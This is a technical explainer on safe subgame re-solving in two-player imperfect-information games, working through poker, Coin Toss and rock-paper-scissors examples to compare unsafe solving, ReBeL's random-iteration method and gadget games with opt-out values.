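# Safe subgame re-solving when the opponent's range is uncertain

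## What re-solving is and what the agent has to know

In re-solving, a game-playing program computes a new strategy during play for the part of the game it has reached. Programs use it in games with hidden information, of which poker is the standard example. Chess programs have always searched forward from the current position, but poker programs began doing so late. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) dates the first real-time attempts to 2006. Poker programs took longer because the best way to continue depends on which cards the opponent probably holds, and the program can't see those while it is deciding, whereas a chess position contains everything that matters to the rest of the game.

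Call the player who re-solves the agent, and the other player the opponent.

### One hand of poker

Much of this research has used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five public cards follow in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. There is a round of betting before the flop and after each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

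Suppose the agent holds the ace and queen of spades. It raises before the flop, the opponent calls, and the flop brings the king of spades, the eight of diamonds and the three of clubs. The opponent now bets half the pot. The public state is everything both players can see, which here means the bets so far and the three cards on the table. The agent also sees its own two cards. That leaves 47 unseen cards, so the opponent might hold any of 1,081 hands. Each hand gives a different state of the game, and the agent cannot tell these states apart. Game theorists call such a set of states an information set, and a player has to follow the same strategy in every state in it.

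To an onlooker who sees neither player's cards, each player has 1,176 possible hands, and there are 1,271,256 possible pairs of hands. The subgame that starts at this public state contains all those pairs and everything that can follow from them. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gives the general definition, in which a subgame that contains a state also contains every state that can follow it and every state that either player cannot distinguish from it. In poker, this amounts to fixing the bets and the public cards.

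The subgame includes hands the agent knows it does not hold, because the opponent cannot rule them out and will respond to the agent's next bet by considering every hand the agent might be betting. So the agent works out a strategy for every hand it could have at this point and then plays the part for ace-queen. Some methods for games with very large public states keep only part of the subgame, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) notes that their guarantees then need extra conditions.

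A player's range is the probability distribution over that player's possible hands, given that play has reached the public state. It follows from the player's strategy by Bayes' rule. Suppose the opponent makes this bet 90% of the time with a pair of eights, which the flop has just turned into three of a kind, and 30% of the time with the seven and six of hearts. After the bet, the odds of any one combination of two eights relative to the seven-six are three times what they were before. Because each player's choices can depend only on that player's own cards, two lists of 1,176 numbers, together with the rule that no card can be in both hands, determine the probabilities of all 1,271,256 pairs of hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) builds its theory of search in such games on this factoring.

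The agent can calculate its own range exactly because it knows the strategy it has been following. The opponent's range depends on the opponent's strategy, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent has some theory of how the opponent plays, it can use that to estimate the range. Otherwise, it can use the uniform range, which gives every possible hand equal weight.

### Equilibrium, exploitability and the blueprint

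A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets. The games here are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same average result, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value against any opponent. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often therefore cannot lose on average.

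The firm safety guarantees are for two-player games. They break down with three or more players, because one opponent's gain may be another opponent's loss. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) could prove safety for these games only conditionally, using a check that the agent runs after each re-solve.

A best response is a strategy that wins as much as possible against a given, fixed strategy of the other player. The exploitability of the agent's strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than against an equilibrium strategy. It is zero for equilibrium strategies and positive for all others. Matches between programs are a poor guide to exploitability. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the paper on a program of that name that beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, gives the example of two earlier programs,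 Act1 and Slumbot. When they played each other, the two were within 20 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, but a search for weaknesses found Act1 less exploitable by 1,300 thousandths per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a near-equilibrium for the whole game at once. Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 3 × 10^14 information sets, and the job took a cluster of 200 computers. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, by the count in Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), which is far too many for that approach. Designers instead solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that groups similar hands together and allows only a few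 bet sizes. They then carry the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy, which the agent has for the whole game before any re-solving, is called the blueprint.

A blueprint of this kind is coarse, so when play reaches a subgame, the agent computes a finer strategy for that subgame alone and uses it in place of the blueprint. Libratus, the first program to defeat top humans at heads-up no-limit hold'em, worked this way. A re-solving method is safe if the resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. This is a weak guarantee, since a safe method may not improve a poor blueprint, but several natural methods don't meet it.

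DeepStack re-solved at every decision instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. Each time, it looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. Between decisions it kept its own range and one number for each hand the opponent could hold.

### What-if values, and the usual solver

Each number in that second list is a counterfactual value: what the opponent would earn on average by reaching this point with this hand. Take a hand *I* of the opponent's at some public state. Let *s* run over the states the opponent cannot tell apart when holding it, one for each hand the agent might have. Let *r(s)* be the probability that the deal and the agent's choices lead to *s*, leaving the opponent's own choices out, and let *u(s)* be the opponent's average payoff from there on. Then

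CV(*I*) = Σ *r(s)* · *u(s)* / Σ *r(s)*

This is a what-if quantity because it leaves out the opponent's own choices. It exists even for a hand with which the opponent would never reach this point, provided the agent's play and the deal allow it. Some papers, including the one by Burch and colleagues, skip the division, which only rescales the number. If the opponent plays a best response to the agent from this point on, the result is the hand's best-response value, BV(*I*). Most guarantees about re-solving reduce to statements about BV(*I*) for each hand.

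Most of these systems also use counterfactual values in their solver, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays the game against itself over many rounds. After each round, at every information set, it compares what each action would have earned with what the current mixture of actions earned, weights the difference by the probability that the deal and the other player allow the situation to arise, and adds it to a running total, the regret for that action. In the next round it plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and if no total is positive, all actions get equal probability. The strategies of single rounds may keep cycling, but their average approaches an equilibrium, and the bound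 on its error after *T* rounds shrinks like 1/√*T*, so four times as many rounds halve it. A popular variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each update. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, call its update rule the workhorse of large-scale solving. They report that updating the two players in turn instead of simultaneously routinely makes it ten to a hundred times faster, and that theory still largely fails to explain why. The safety guarantees hold for any solver that converges to an equilibrium, and Kubicek and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of CFR.

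### Coin Toss

Poker is too big to work through by hand, so Brown and Sandholm use a game called Coin Toss, in which every quantity above can be calculated in one line.

A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only the opponent sees it, so the face of the coin is the opponent's private hand. The opponent then chooses Sell or Play. Sell is worth 0.5 to the opponent on Heads and −0.5 on Tails. (Sell may lead to a further subgame, but only its average payoff matters.) After Play, the agent, who has not seen the coin, guesses Heads, guesses Tails or forfeits. The opponent loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if the guess is wrong or the agent forfeits. The agent's payoffs are the reverse. Forfeiting is never sensible, since a guess might be right, but the game includes it so that the blueprint can make a mistake.

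Let *h* be the probability that the agent guesses Heads and *t* the probability that it guesses Tails. With a Heads coin, Play earns the opponent 1 − 2*h* on average, and with a Tails coin 1 − 2*t*. An opponent who always sells averages 0, so the agent can never hold the opponent below 0. To hold the opponent to exactly 0, the agent has to make sure that Play beats Sell with neither face:

- with Heads, 1 − 2*h* ≤ 0.5, so *h* must be at least 1/4;
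- with Tails, 1 − 2*t* ≤ −0.5, so *t* must be at least 3/4.

Only one strategy satisfies both conditions, guessing Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. The value of the game is 0. (Brown and Sandholm swap the two percentages in a later passage of the same paper, but the arithmetic supports the order given here.) The agent guesses Tails more often because of what the opponent can get by selling. An opponent with a Heads coin can get 0.5 by selling, so the agent loses nothing by letting Play be worth up to 0.5 with Heads. An opponent with a Tails coin loses by selling and would prefer to play, so the agent has to guess Tails often enough that Play is no better than Sell.

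Since the value is 0, the last column of the following table is also the exploitability of each strategy.

| Agent's strategy after Play | Play earns with Heads | Play earns with Tails | Opponent's best response | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess Heads | −1 | 1 | Sell Heads, Play Tails | 0.75 |
| Always guess Tails | 1 | −1 | Play Heads, Sell Tails | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | any | 0 |
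| Heads 1/2, Tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | Sell Heads, Play Tails | 0.5 |

If the Sell values are reversed, so that selling pays −0.5 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails, the same two conditions require *h* to be at least 3/4 and *t* at least 1/4, and the agent should guess Heads 75% of the time. The Play subgame still has the same coin, guesses and payoffs. A program that took only this subgame as input would have to return the same strategy in both games, and that strategy would be exploitable by at least 0.25 in one of them. An agent that still guessed Heads 25% of the time in the reversed game would lose 0.5 on average to a best response. An agent therefore cannot solve a subgame in isolation in a game with hidden information, because the right strategy depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere.

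Even a perfect estimate of the opponent's range is not enough for safe re-solving, as Burch and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses first, in secret, and the agent's reply is the subgame. At equilibrium the opponent's range is one third each rock, paper and scissors. Every reply earns 0 on average against that range, so a solver that takes the range as fixed may return "always rock", which loses every time to an opponent who shifts to paper. Unsafe solving, which treats the estimated range as certainly right, runs this risk however good the estimate. The safe alternative, known as a gadget game, lets the opponent take a set payoff with each hand instead of entering the subgame.

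Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for Coin Toss supplies those payoffs. In it the opponent chooses Play 3/4 of the time with Heads and 1/2 of the time with Tails, and the agent guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise, as in the last row of the table. The best-response values are then BV(Heads) = 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 and BV(Tails) = 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. A best-responding opponent gets 0.5 by selling with Heads and 0.5 by playing with Tails, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.5. An opponent who followed the blueprint would average only 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125 with Heads and 1/2 × 0.5 − 1/2 × 0.5 = 0 with Tails, or about 0.06 overall. An agent that judged its strategy by results against that opponent would wrongly conclude that it was close to unexploitable.

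Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that it is easy to see how to improve this blueprint. In Coin Toss, if the agent guesses Tails whenever it would have forfeited, BV(Tails) falls from 0.5 to 0, BV(Heads) stays at 0, and exploitability drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Real blueprints are often far from optimal for less obvious reasons, because the solver stopped early or the abstraction was too coarse.

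## Estimating the opponent's range, and the cost of trusting the estimate

The blueprint contains a strategy for both players, so it also models how the opponent plays. In the Coin Toss blueprint, the opponent chooses Play 3/4 of the time with Heads and 1/2 of the time with Tails. The coin is fair, so the probability of Heads followed by Play is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the probability of Tails followed by Play is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Bayes' rule divides each number by their sum, 5/8, so an agent that sees Play and trusts the blueprint assigns a probability of 60% to Heads and 40% to Tails.

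An agent that has re-solved earlier in the hand can use that solution instead. The re-solve produces a strategy for each player, and when the opponent next acts, the agent updates its estimate of the opponent's range by applying Bayes' rule to the opponent's strategy. That strategy is finer than the blueprint, but the update starts from the range the agent assumed at the earlier re-solve, so any error in that range carries over.

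### The calculation in a full-size poker game

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, were the first to do this in a competitive no-limit hold'em program, which followed its blueprint up to the river and then re-solved using both players' ranges from the blueprint. With five public cards on the table, there are 1,081 possible hands per player, or about 1.17 million pairs of hands. Looking up the blueprint's betting probabilities for every pair would take too long during play because the blueprint is a huge file. Earlier programs had saved time by treating the two players' hands as independent, which is wrong because no card can be in both.

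The faster method looks up each hand once per player and records the probability that the player would have bet as observed, which gives one list per player. The program then multiplies the two probabilities for each pair of hands, enters zero if the hands share a card, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It still goes through every pair, but each pair now needs only a multiplication and a check against a prepared table of conflicting hands. In one example hand, this step took 0.43 seconds out of about 7.

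The program also grouped hands by their chance of winning against the estimated range and treated the hands in each group alike. In the example hand, it held a ten and an eight on a board of king, queen, jack, six and two. More than a quarter of all possible hands are worse than that, yet the program put its chance of winning at zero because, in the blueprint, the opponent never reaches that point with any of them. That estimate is reliable only if the blueprint is right about which hands the opponent would hold there.

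Re-solving raised the program's winnings by 87 ± 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot, the strongest programs of the 2013 computer poker competition, counting only hands that reached the river. The new river strategy was also an exact solution of a finer abstraction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the range estimate.

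### How the estimate goes wrong

Sometimes the blueprint is poor. Ganzfried and Sandholm mention a no-limit program whose strategy was exploitable for 800 thousandths of a big blind per hand even within its own abstraction, which is worse than folding every hand. Applying Bayes' rule to such a blueprint carries its errors into the estimated range. Abstraction adds another error because a blueprint that groups several hands together makes each bet equally often with all of them, so seeing a bet can't change their relative odds.

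The opponent may also play a different strategy from the blueprint's. In the earlier flop example, if the opponent bets 30% of the time with the eights and 90% with the seven-six, the reverse of what the agent assumes, the agent's odds on the eights are nine times too high. A good player can cause such errors on purpose. In Coin Toss, if the opponent plays only with Tails, the agent believes the probability of Heads is 60% when it is actually zero. Even a perfect blueprint would not rule out a mismatch, since a game can have many equilibria and the opponent may be following another one.

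Finally, the opponent may make a bet that the blueprint's opponent never makes with any hand. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the range is undefined. The traditional fix, action translation, treats the bet as a nearby one that the blueprint includes. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of a 10,000 bet into a pot of 5,000, which the program treats as a bet of 5,000. If the program calls, it records the pot as 15,000 when it is really 25,000. Their river solver corrects the pot and the remaining chips before it starts, but it still uses the range for a bet of 5,000.

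DeepStack avoids the problem because, for each opponent hand, it tracks a limit on what that hand can earn rather than a probability. Schmid explains that the limit from just before a surprising bet still holds after it, because a best-responding opponent cannot earn more by making one particular bet than by choosing freely among all bets.

### Learning the opponent's strategy from earlier hands

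The agent can try to learn how this opponent plays, instead of relying on the blueprint, and apply Bayes' rule to the learned strategy to estimate the opponent's range. In rock-paper-scissors, it can count how often the opponent plays each move. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show any cards, so the agent often can't tell which hand the player held when taking each action. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) examines how the usual substitutes for counting handle the easiest kind of opponent, one who never changes strategy.

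Bayesian Best Response had been the most successful of them. Before the match, it draws a small number of complete strategies at random from a prior distribution. After each hand, it updates the probability of each one and plays a best response to their weighted average. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as hands accumulate, whichever strategies it drew. Two examples in rock-paper-scissors show that Bayesian Best Response is not consistent.

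Suppose the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, and the three drawn strategies play it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No weighted average of those strategies plays rock more than 50% of the time. Now suppose the opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the drawn strategies, listing rock, paper and scissors in order, are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their unweighted average matches the opponent exactly. But if the opponent shows each action equally often over *t* rounds, the weight on a drawn strategy is proportional to the product of its three numbers, raised to the power *t*/3. The products are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. After 300 rounds, the weight on (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is more than 600 times the next largest, and more data shifts the weight further toward this incorrect strategy.

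Ganzfried's remedy searches over all strategies instead of a few sampled ones. It describes a strategy by the probability of each sequence of the opponent's actions with each hand. The probability of what the agent saw is then a weighted sum over the hands the opponent might have held. The logarithm of this sum is concave, so if the prior's parameters are at least 1, every local maximum in the search for the most probable strategy is a global one. The estimate converges to the truth if the opponent's strategy is fixed and the agent keeps using, often enough, a set of strategies whose results together determine that strategy. Always playing a best response to the current model may not be enough, because an agent that stops calling bets, for example, stops seeing which hands the opponent bets with.

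In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single bet, Ganzfried ran the methods for 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. By the end, the new method was earning 0.573 per hand. A true best response earned 0.576, the three sampling methods between 0.537 and 0.557, and the most profitable equilibrium strategy 0.173. The sampling methods earned most of what a best response would even though their model was wrong, but the opponents were drawn from the prior they assumed. These results don't cover opponents who switch strategies after a few hundred hands.

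### Unsafe solving in Coin Toss

Unsafe solving deals the opponent's hand from the estimated range, finds an equilibrium of the resulting game, and plays the agent's strategy from that equilibrium. The opponent in that game can respond in any way after the subgame begins but can't change which hands reach it.

With a range of 60% Heads and 40% Tails, and with *h* and *t* again standing for the probabilities that the agent guesses Heads and Tails, the opponent earns on average

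0.6(1 − 2*h*) + 0.4(1 − 2*t*) = 1 − 1.2*h* − 0.8*t*

The agent minimizes this by always guessing Heads, which gives −0.2. The same formula gives 0.2 for the blueprint and 0.1 for the true equilibrium strategy, so the solver rejects both. This is the right choice against an opponent who does follow the blueprint, and it takes the agent from losing 0.06 per game to winning 0.19.

But re-solving has raised the agent's exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75, because the opponent can sell with Heads and play with Tails. The margins, measured from the blueprint's best-response values of 0 and 0.5, are 0 − (−1) = 1 for Heads and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for Tails. The agent now does much better against Heads, which the opponent will sell, but worse against Tails, which the opponent will play.

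A more accurate estimate would not fix this. The solver returns "always Heads" for any range above 50% Heads and "always Tails" for any range below it, so estimates of 51% and 49% lead to exploitabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two guesses is a solution, so the solver may not return the correct one, 25% Heads and 75% Tails. The range is 50% in every equilibrium where the opponent sometimes chooses Play, because if the opponent chose Play more often with one face, the agent could profit by guessing that face.

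Ganzfried and Sandholm offer a condition that could explain why unsafe solving helped their poker program. Suppose that every strategy with exploitability above ε in the whole game also has exploitability above δ inside the subgame. Then a solver that is accurate to within δ in the subgame produces a strategy with exploitability of at most ε. They admit that the result is somewhat trivial, but it shows the importance of how much the opponent can still punish mistakes after the subgame begins. In Coin Toss and rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has no more moves and so can't punish them at all. A poker opponent can still bet, but Brown and Sandholm found that even in poker unsafe solving only sometimes gives low exploitability.

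### Assuming a range without estimating the opponent

In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) describe their program, ReBeL, and a way to solve subgames from an assumed range, with no opt-out for the opponent, and still approximate an equilibrium. They argue that the extra constraints in safe methods hurt performance in practice, and note that every earlier search-based program for games with hidden information used unsafe solving at least part of the time.

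ReBeL works with public belief states, each of which consists of a public state and both players' ranges. A card game in which neither player may look at their own card illustrates the idea. On each turn, the player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who can see the card draws the action. Everyone can then update both ranges by Bayes' rule, and both players have the same information. Brown and colleagues show that this game is strategically identical to the ordinary one if the players know each other's strategies, which is true when a program plays against itself in training but not when it plays an opponent whose strategy it doesn't know.

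Their example of the difficulty is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium both players choose rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time. Suppose the agent moves second and a long CFR run estimates the opponent's strategy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Against that range, rock and paper each earn 0.0001 on average and scissors loses, so unsafe solving may return "always paper". An opponent who knows the algorithm then plays scissors and wins 2 every time.

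ReBeL chooses one of the CFR iterations at random, assumes that both players have been following their strategies from that iteration, and carries the resulting ranges into the next subgame. Coin Toss is small enough to work through this by hand. We run CFR on the opponent's choice between Sell and Play, and in each iteration we solve the Play subgame exactly for that iteration's range. When the two guesses tie, the solver returns Heads.

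| Iteration | Opponent plays with Heads | Opponent plays with Tails | Range after Play | Agent's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% Heads | Heads |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% Heads | Tails |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 25% Heads | Tails |

If the agent guesses Heads, Play is worth 1.5 less than Sell to an opponent with a Heads coin and 1.5 more with a Tails coin. If it guesses Tails, Play is worth 0.5 more than Sell with a Heads coin and 0.5 less with a Tails coin. It takes three Tails guesses to cancel one Heads guess, and from iteration 5 the same sequence of guesses repeats. Every iteration prescribes a pure guess, which an opponent could exploit for 0.75 if it is Heads or 0.25 if it is Tails. But an opponent who knows the table and not the chosen row faces an agent that guesses Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%, which is the equilibrium strategy.

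The general proof follows the same argument. Playing CFR's average strategy is equivalent to picking one iteration at random before the game and following it throughout. When play leaves the part of the game that ReBeL has solved, ReBeL solves the next part from the ranges of the chosen iteration, just as in training it valued each later subgame from the ranges of the current iteration. Averaged over its random choices, ReBeL therefore plays the average strategy of CFR-D, which Burch and colleagues designed to solve a game in pieces and had already proved to converge. Brown and colleagues apply this argument backward from the end of the game, one level at a time.

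Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. It requires that the network which estimates values at the edge of each search has an error of at most δ at every belief state that can arise there, that the program uses *T* CFR iterations per subgame, and that it makes no exploratory moves. Its play is then, in expectation, within *C*₁δ + *C*₂/√*T* of an equilibrium, where the constants depend on the game. (The printed theorem has an extra δ in the second term, but the proof leads to this form. With a perfect network, the printed bound would be zero after a single iteration.)

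ReBeL's ranges keep the agent's choices in different subgames coordinated. They need not resemble the opponent's real range, and the agent treats a player who never bluffs the same as one who always does. The theorem does not establish that it is sound to replace these ranges with an estimate of how a particular opponent plays. An agent that replaced them with the blueprint's 60% Heads would go back to always guessing Heads.

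The random choice must also be fresh and secret every time. Schmid gives the example of a program that plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation. Its average play matches the equilibrium strategy, but anyone who notices the pattern can beat it. For this reason, *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) argues against measuring such programs by the exploitability of a fixed strategy. It proposes soundness instead, which compares a program's expected result against any opponent, over any number of games, with that of a near-equilibrium strategy.

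Brown and colleagues tested the argument in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game small enough that exploitability can be measured. ReBeL's strategy, averaged over 1,024 playthroughs, had an exploitability between 0.015 and 0.024 in the three larger variants, roughly ten times that of CFR run on the whole game for as many iterations. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 ± 69 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands.

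### Objections and successors

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) lists four drawbacks of ReBeL's approach. After a search, the program has to follow the resulting strategy to the end of the part of the game it searched, so it can't search again after every move. The search algorithm has to be a regret-minimizing one like CFR. The number of iterations in a match has to equal the number in training, so extra computing time doesn't help. Finally, a tiny change in the range can change the strategy completely, as it does at 50% in Coin Toss.

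They propose instead adding a small reward for randomness to each player's payoff. Every subgame then has exactly one equilibrium for any given range, so a solver that starts from the right range must return that subgame's part of the full game's equilibrium. In Coin Toss, let the reward be 0.1 times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the player's choice. If *q* is the probability of Heads, the agent now guesses Heads and Tails in the ratio e^((4*q* − 2)/0.1) to 1. At a range of about 47% Heads, roughly the range in the new equilibrium, the agent guesses Heads about once for every three guesses of Tails.

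The reward means that the agent solves a slightly different game. Its exploitability in the original game is at most α*T*|log ε|, where α is the weight on the reward, *T* is now the maximum number of moves in the game, and ε is the smallest probability in the reference strategy that the reward pulls the players toward. When Sokota and colleagues gradually shrank the reward in the modified rock-paper-scissors game, exploitability fell to zero, but it stayed high without any reward. The method still needs the equilibrium range. If the agent uses the blueprint's 60% instead, the ratio becomes e^4, or about 55 to 1, so it guesses Heads 98% of the time.

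*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles, takes its belief states and CFR solve from ReBeL and a later system, Student of Games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the principle that a search can restart from a public belief state, with ranges computed from the players' known strategies. A real opponent's strategy is unknown, so ReBeL needs the random iteration.

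A separate line of work does not solve the subgame. ReBeL's networks need a number for every hand each player might hold, which is impossible in Stratego, a board game with more than 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that trains a network on self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos samples from that network, plays out each candidate move against those samples, and makes one limited adjustment to the strategy it had already learned.

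Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that this kind of update improves play in fully cooperative games, but they had only experiments for two-player zero-sum games. Ataraxos later beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It estimated what his pieces were by assuming that he played as it did. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks and twenty games to look for a weakness. The result is good evidence of strength against people, but it does not limit how much a best response could win.

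## Re-solving with an opt-out for every opponent hand

The gadget game of Burch and colleagues limits what a best response can win, which even a good estimate of the opponent's range does not do. To use it, the agent needs one number for each hand the opponent could hold, the opt-out value w(*I*), and no estimate of the range. In the basic version, w(*I*) is BV(*I*) against the blueprint, which is the most the opponent could earn with that hand if the agent kept playing the blueprint.

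### Building the gadget game

For each state *s* where the subgame can begin, let *r(s)* be the probability that the deal and the agent's own choices lead to *s*, and let *k* be the sum of *r(s)* over all these states. The gadget game has three steps.

1. Chance deals both players' hands, choosing each state *s* with probability *r(s)*/*k*.
2. The opponent looks at the hand, *I*, and either opts out or enters. Opting out ends the game and pays the opponent w(*I*).
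3. If the opponent enters, play continues from *s* with the rules and payoffs of the original game.

(Burch and colleagues also multiply every payoff by *k*, which keeps the totals in the units of the full game and does not affect the solution.)

The deal reflects the agent's range but ignores the opponent's earlier choices. In the earlier flop example, suppose the agent always raises before the flop with a pair of aces but raises only a fifth of the time with the nine and seven of clubs. The gadget game then deals the agent any one pair of aces five times as often as the nine-seven. The opponent's bet on the flop made a pair of eights three times as likely relative to the seven-six of hearts, but the gadget game still deals the opponent those two hands about equally often. The frequencies can differ slightly because the players can't hold the same card, so an opponent hand with an ace is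 rarer if the agent often has aces.

The gadget game deals hand *I* to the opponent with probability *q(I)*. In Coin Toss the agent has not acted before Play, so *q* is 1/2 for each face. The opt-out values are the blueprint values, BV(Heads) = 0 and BV(Tails) = 0.5.

The agent needs an opt-out value even for hands that a sensible opponent would never bring to the subgame. A best response to the Coin Toss blueprint sells every Heads coin, but the gadget game still needs the value of playing a Heads coin. Some solvers give wrong values for such hands, because a best response can play them in any way in the subgame without lowering its overall value. Burch and colleagues note that CFR avoids this problem, and that other solvers can be followed by another pass that computes the best play for these hands.

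### What the agent minimizes

Fix the agent's strategy in the subgame. With hand *I*, the opponent gets w(*I*) by opting out and at most BV(*I*) by entering. The choice with one hand doesn't restrict the choice with another, so a best-responding opponent takes the larger amount every time and earns on average

*V* = Σ *q(I)* · max(w(*I*), BV(*I*))

The agent looks for the strategy that minimizes *V*. Moravčík and colleagues prove this formula in the supplement to the DeepStack paper. They write it without the weights *q(I)*, which is equivalent to using values already multiplied by those weights.

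For Coin Toss, with *h* and *t* again the probabilities of guessing Heads and Tails,

*V* = ½ · max(0, 1 − 2*h*) + ½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2*t*)

The blueprint gives the opponent 0.25 on average. Always guessing Heads, which unsafe solving chose, gives the opponent 0.5, because they opt out with Heads and enter with Tails to win 1. The solver therefore rejects it.

### Why the agent needs no estimate

If the opponent enters with probability *e(I)* when holding hand *I*, the range inside the subgame is proportional to *q(I)* · *e(I)*. An opponent who always enters with Heads and enters two thirds of the time with Tails produces the blueprint's range of 60% Heads. One who enters only with Tails produces the range that unsafe solving did so badly against. The opponent can produce any range over the hands in the deal this way, and the agent's solution has to hold up against all of them.

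The opponent must give up w(*I*) to enter with a hand, however, so the opt-out values supply information about the rest of the game that the subgame lacks. The two versions of Coin Toss in the first section, one with the Sell values swapped, have identical Play subgames but different correct strategies. In the original game, the equilibrium values of Play are 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails. If the agent uses these as opt-outs, the only strategy that gives the opponent no reason to enter is to guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. In the swapped game, the opt-outs are −0.5 and 0.5, so the agent must guess Heads 75% of the time.

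In the original game with these opt-outs, the opponent's equilibrium strategies in the gadget game are those that enter equally often with both faces, so the solver finds the equilibrium range of 50% without being given it. At that range, unsafe solving rates all mixtures of guesses equally, but the opt-out values determine the right one. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018) state the general result in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*: if the opt-out values come from an equilibrium of the whole game, an exact solution of the gadget game leaves the agent unexploitable.

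The same method applies to rock-paper-scissors, where unsafe solving could return "always rock". The opponent's secret move corresponds to the hand, and each move has an opt-out value of 0. To keep the opponent's rock from earning more than 0, the agent must play paper at least as often as scissors. Likewise, it must play scissors at least as often as rock to limit paper, and rock at least as often as paper to limit scissors. Only playing each move a third of the time meets all three conditions.

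### Why the solution is safe

Under the blueprint, BV(*I*) = w(*I*) for every hand, because the agent set the opt-out values that way. The opponent therefore earns Σ *q(I)* · w(*I*) in the gadget game. No agent strategy can lower this total, because the opponent can opt out with every hand. So this sum is the value of the gadget game, and the blueprint is one of its solutions.

Any other exact solution must give the same total. Each term in *V* is at least *q(I)* · w(*I*), so if a single hand had BV(*I*) above w(*I*), the total would be too high. Therefore BV(*I*) ≤ w(*I*) for every hand in the deal, which means no margin is negative.

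It remains to show that a best response to the agent's whole strategy has not improved. Take any strategy of the opponent's, and let *p(I)* be the probability that the opponent's own choices lead to the subgame with hand *I*. When play ends outside the subgame, the opponent earns the same as before, because the agent plays the blueprint there. Inside it, the opponent earns at most BV(*I*) with each hand. Compare this with an opponent who faces the blueprint, makes the same choices up to the subgame and then plays a best response. The re-solved strategy gives the first opponent more than the second by at most

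*k* · Σ *p(I)* · *q(I)* · [new BV(*I*) − old BV(*I*)]

No term in this sum is positive, so the opponent can do no better than before. This is the core of Lemma 3 in the DeepStack supplement. Burch and colleagues get the same result by working backward from the subgame. At each earlier decision the opponent takes the best available action, and if no action's value has risen, the value of the best action hasn't risen either.

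The expression also gives the agent's loss when a margin is negative. If the agent always guesses Heads in Coin Toss, a best-responding opponent plays only with Tails, whose value has risen from 0.5 to 1. Tails has probability ½, so the agent loses an extra ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, the amount that unsafe solving added to the blueprint's exploitability.

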